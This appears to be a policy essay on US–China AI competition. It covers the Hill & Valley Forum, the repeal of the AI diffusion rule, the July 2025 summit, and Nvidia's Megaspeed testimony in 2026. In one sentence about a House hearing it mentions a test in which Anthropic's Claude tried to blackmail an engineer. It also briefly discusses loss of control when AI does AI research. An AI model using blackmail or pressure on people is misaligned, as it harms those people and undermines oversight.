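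Qasar Younis had the most developed position. His company, Applied Intuition, makes software for autonomous vehicles, including military ones, so he had reason to worry about Chinese spies, but he still wanted the United States to admit people with doctorates from China and Russia. He asked for rules aimed at specific risks from specific countries, "but not everybody". Such rules are hard to apply because an immigration officer has little evidence for judging whether a young physicist will one day pass secrets to Beijing. But a broad crackdown would certainly keep out some useful researchers, and a large share of the leading researchers who had trained in China were already working outside it, many of them in the United States.

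Most of these speakers avoided blaming the administration. Confino noted that none of them mentioned the Republican quarrel earlier that year over H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers. But Jack Reed, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, said that "threatening people with immigration" would "cut down on our talent and on our institutional capacity to innovate", and he pointed out that cuts to university funding had stopped research already under way.

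Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, also criticised the administration's first 100 days. She objected to its cuts to key programmes and argued that US cuts to foreign aid had given China openings to gain influence, according to Helberg and colleagues. She blamed Congress too for repeatedly failing to pass budgets on time, which leaves defence companies unable to plan. Like Reed, she used the race with China to argue against the administration, since cutting research and frightening off scientists made little sense if the contest was as serious as Burgum and Waltz said.

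### Jack Clark and AI safety

None of the 22 recordings is mainly about AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. The summaries could easily have missed a passing remark about these dangers, but they show that the programme gave them little time. Khosla spent under three minutes on safety and, according to the notes, discussed how to balance it against "the more immediate threat of Chinese AI dominance".

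The other likely place was the session with Rounds and Anthropic's Jack Clark, moderated by the investor Ravi Mhatre. They spent about two and a half minutes on how to balance the speed of innovation with "necessary security controls". Security usually means stopping people from stealing or misusing a model, while safety also covers what the model might do by itself. Later they spent about a minute on when AI would be able to write code and do AI research. That question is closely related to loss of control, because an AI that can improve AI might advance faster than people can check it.

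The panel also covered DeepSeek and export controls, which Anthropic was asking the Commerce Department to tighten that week. But the only points the notes attribute to Clark by name are about AI speeding up scientific research. Newcomer thought leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed much of the forum's America-first vision, although it no longer included even token support for safety.

Clark's position is much clearer from his testimony to the House Select Committee on China eight weeks later. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to get safety right. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "a whole pile of other work" to do.

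### Is it a race?

One criticism of the forum's view of China is that it served the commercial interests of the people who held it. Schimpf, who thought weapons production would be decisive, sold weapons. Litinsky, who thought the same of minerals, ran a mining business, and OpenAI's investors wanted American models to win. Black, who reported from the Capitol, accepted that the fear of China might be sincere, but saw it as a sign of a "militarized innovation economy" run by people who cared more about dominance than about diplomacy or free trade. The commercial interests are a good reason to check these people's claims, though people often work on a problem because they already think it matters.

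Speakers also disagreed about what China wanted. In the notes on his session, Rounds describes a China determined to reach parity with the United States in AI, while Khosla feared Chinese dominance. A country seeking parity might accept limits that bound both sides, but Khosla said AI treaties could never work because neither side could verify the other's compliance. The difficulty of verification is the strongest part of the case for racing, but Khosla overstated it. Inspectors could look for the sites where the largest models are trained, which hold thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a town. Checking what a country did with a finished model would be much harder.

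John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, defended the race by pointing to how Beijing uses AI. Opening the June hearing, he said that DeepSeek had distilled American models, meaning that it had trained its own models on their answers, and that investigators had linked DeepSeek to censorship, propaganda and military use (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). If he is right, it matters a great deal who supplies the world's AI, but that does not mean the race has a finish line or that the first country to reach it wins permanently.

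The more serious objection is that racing makes AI less safe. If the best American models are six months ahead and a thorough safety test takes three months, a company that runs the test would use up half of that lead. A government that believes the race is existential will be reluctant to require the test. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the same hearing showed "way too much obsession" with beating China, although he thought Congress was improving. The hearing was partly evidence against his complaint, because the senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about rogue AI, and a Republican asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, even though the official subject was why American AI must lead.

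Clark gives the best reply, accepting that safety matters while still offering a reason to stay ahead. A country with a large lead has time to slow down and test, and a country that is behind has little influence over how others build AI. But a lead over China helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, so each could feel unable to slow down even if China were years behind.

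The race was still the main theme at the next forum, in March 2026, where Senator Jim Banks called it "a moral fight", according to *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026). But speakers were now divided over whether American companies should sell their best chips abroad, and some implicitly criticized Nvidia without naming it. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that China was mostly putting AI to practical economic use while American labs were obsessed with building human-level AI, which suggests that the two countries may have different goals.

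## David Sacks, the repeal of the diffusion rule and the July summit

David Sacks was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post the press called "AI czar". His venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Airbnb, Reddit and the weapons maker Anduril, and he co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast about technology and politics. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024. According to *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025), he said he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on the podcast.

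There is no good evidence that Sacks spoke at the forum on 30 April 2025. He does not appear in the founders' notes on the day's recordings, in news reports of the speeches or in the list of headliners published by Helberg and colleagues. That list ends with "and more", so he may have attended or made a few unrecorded remarks. Another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, was a headliner, which may have caused some confusion. The July summit probably caused more, because the forum co-hosted it and Sacks certainly spoke there.

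### How the administration dropped the rule

Officials were already rewriting the diffusion rule when the forum met. They were reportedly considering lowering the limit on small orders, which would have made the rule stricter.

On 9 May, Sacks wrote on X that "to win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go", as Klimasinska reported in *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (2025). By then Bloomberg had already run a story headlined "Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions". The post is therefore weak evidence that Sacks brought about the repeal, though it shows that he wanted it.

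The Commerce Department announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The diplomatic complaint was fair, since the middle tier included several close partners.

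The "rescission" did not immediately repeal the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told his officials not to enforce it, and the bureau promised to publish a formal repeal and a replacement later. The formal repeal took eighteen months. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts had restated earlier guidance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

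The bureau issued three guidance documents with the announcement, but none of them replaced the country caps. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists all three. One warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, carried a legal risk. Another warned of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, and the third advised companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion.

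In July, the administration also reversed its April decision on the H20 and agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China. This is harder to reconcile with what officials had said in May. Kessler had promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and his bureau had warned about American chips running Chinese models. The H20 is particularly good at running models because of its high memory bandwidth.

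### Sacks's reasons, and the objections

Sacks explained his thinking in June at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025). He said Biden's rule had "made diffusion a bad word" when the spread of American technology should be welcome. The administration had just announced a plan with the United Arab Emirates for the largest AI campus outside the United States. He said of Biden's earlier limits on chips for the Gulf, "We're basically going to push them into the arms of China." He added that the United States would have lost if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years.

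This was close to Huang's argument that limits help Chinese chipmakers, and it had the same weakness. Sacks said China was three to six months behind in AI. The White House later said he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Such a small gap in chips would make Huawei a serious alternative for a Gulf buyer, but only if Huawei had chips to spare.

Sacks also thought smuggling was easy to prevent. He said AI chips come in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons, so "they don't walk out doors", and anyone can check that they are where they should be. Huang had made nearly the same argument in Taipei on 17 May. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, and that customers monitored themselves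 carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

A two-ton rack won't fit in a suitcase, but freight companies move loads that heavy every day. A smuggler can send a rack to a false address before it reaches the data centre named on the paperwork, and older restricted chips come in much smaller servers. A Chinese company can also rent a rack in Malaysia over the internet, without moving any hardware. Sacks was right that a large installation is easy to inspect, but inspectors have to visit it more than once.

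People who wanted stricter limits had evidence that diversion was already happening. Anthropic had cited documented cases in its April submission, and Singapore was investigating Nvidia shipments when Huang spoke in Taipei. Even a low rate of diversion matters when exports are large. If a region imports 500,000 chips and smugglers divert 2% of them, they get 10,000 chips.

In Congress, a bipartisan group proposed a bill to require advanced chips to include a mechanism for verifying their location. This would have made it routine to check the claim Sacks was confident about. Some technology policy experts objected that the requirement would be hard to implement and could drive trading partners to foreign chips without it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). The second objection is the same as Sacks's worry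 about Huawei, but it concerns a much milder measure than a cap.

### The July summit

The "Winning the AI Race" summit took place on 23 July 2025 in Washington's Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. *All-In* and the Hill & Valley Forum hosted it as a live podcast before several hundred people. Sacks shared the stage with his co-hosts and with Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett. They discussed the administration's new AI Action Plan and interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, Huang, and Lisa Su, the chief executive of Nvidia's competitor AMD. An announcement reposted by Whom You Know (2025) also listed Palantir's Shyam Sankar and MP Materials' James Litinsky. It named Helberg, who was still waiting for his State Department post, as moderator of a conversation with senior officials.

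Sacks opened by saying that the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable". He and Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist turned White House adviser, had produced the plan under discussion. Because Sacks was also the host and a government official, hard questions about the plan were unlikely.

Trump spoke for about 54 minutes, according to the timings in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025) reported that he promised to make the country an "AI export powerhouse" and signed three orders. Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) summarised their aims as speeding up permits for data centres, financing exports of technology, and stopping the government from using AI models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion.

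The stated aim of the export order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to get other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The "stack" is the whole set of products, from chips to models and applications, that companies would sell abroad as a package. The plan gave the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and two development finance agencies roles in promoting these exports, according to Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump's officials were now offering to help pay for chips that Biden's had rationed for most of the world.

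The plan also had a section on enforcement, in which the White House recommended four main measures:

- using location verification on advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern
- working with the intelligence agencies to find out where diversion was happening
- checking more often on how buyers used the chips in high-risk countries
- controlling the component systems of chipmaking machines, and not only complete machines

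The last of these addressed a gap, since China could buy parts for machines it could not buy whole. The other three suggest that the administration took diversion more seriously in writing than Sacks had in June. But they were recommendations, whereas the summit's orders dealt with building and selling.

Huang was among the plan's most enthusiastic supporters. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) led with his remark that America's unique advantage was "President Trump". He also told Fox that Trump would spread American technology around the world "at an incredible rate" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO says Trump's AI plan will 'fundamentally change' US' position*). He had asked for this when he spoke to reporters on 30 April.

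### Did the forum influence these decisions?

The forum and the administration had many people in common. Helberg, a founder of the forum, was also an administration nominee. Huang, Litinsky and Friedberg took part in both the April forum and the July summit, and Sacks's firm had invested in Anduril, whose chief executive spoke at the forum.

The timing is only weak evidence that the forum influenced policy. The repeal came thirteen days after the forum, but the compliance deadline would have forced a decision by then anyway. Officials had begun work on the rule before the forum met, and neither Huang on stage nor Lutnick at the dinner brought up export controls. Trump had commissioned the Action Plan soon after taking office in January, so the July summit only launched a finished document.

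Better evidence of Nvidia's influence comes from outside the forum. Huang made his case to House members in a closed meeting that same week, and in mid-May he joined the president's delegation to the Middle East. He still had access to the administration in November 2026, when he was briefly absent as chief executive. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump telephoned him twice during that absence and Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

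The Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described Trump's plan in its headline as leaning heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. That seems right, but the ideas need not have come from the forum, since Trump had hired Sacks, who already believed in them.

### Chip sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 the administration eased export controls on chips much more powerful than the H20. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials would review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which nine months earlier the government had treated as too dangerous to sell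 to China without a licence.

The conditions were meant to put American buyers first. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The exporter could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

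Officials would still reject sales to a Chinese company's data centre outside China by default. The company could therefore get H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, even though American inspectors would probably have found a Malaysian site easier to visit.

Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If so, the case-by-case review may have been less careful than the rule implied. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of failing to vet the applications properly. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

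That month the bureau finally issued something like a replacement for the diffusion rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed most of the old one, including the controls on model weights. The bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It is unusual for an agency to disclaim authorship of its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Lutnick that month for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that officials suspected of diverting chips.

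The new rule has no tiers or national caps. Its main target is remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

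The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). All five had been in Biden's middle tier. The administration had thus returned to one of Biden's two original worries, that Chinese companies were getting chips through third countries, but its remedy was narrower.

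### Megaspeed and the hearings of December 2026

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips in deals reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China. US officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed this and had never given her confidential information.

Nvidia says it acted before the government told it to. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025, although Megaspeed was not on the government's trade blacklist and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts this with the government's timeline, which shows that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records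 in May 2025.

Huang said that same month that there was no evidence of any diversion. The request did not prove diversion, and it may have arrived after he spoke or without his knowledge. But within weeks Nvidia had stopped selling to a customer that investigators were asking about. At about the same time, Sacks told an audience in Washington that chips were very easy to track.

Huang's position shifted over three days in December 2026. On 1 December he began a closed interview with two House committees by stating that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The interview lasted more than 11 hours. By the end, according to Meeks, he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, though not that Megaspeed had sent them. The Republican majority's summary said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed,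 what checks it had made or why it had stopped.

On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he put the denial in the past tense: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that recent media reports had raised more questions and that Nvidia was still investigating. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Under questioning he conceded that, "regretfully", he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia's chips.

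Huang blamed a long supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, and "along the path, there are sources of leakages", he said, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that the end users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world". In 2025, he and Sacks had said almost the opposite, that the customers were policing themselves and that anyone could check where the machines were.

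Nvidia now has software, Fleet Intelligence, that identifies and locates its chips to help detect smuggling. It has also created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might refuse the software. Smugglers would presumably be especially likely to refuse it, which is the main argument for making location checks compulsory.

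Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. "I made statements that were truthful," he said (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His 2025 claim of "no evidence" was wrong, given the cases already on record when he made it, but this does not show that he knew that. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

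Both parties are now asking what the government knew. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. If officials suspected Megaspeed and never warned Nvidia, that would strengthen Huang's defence and weaken Lutnick's position. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
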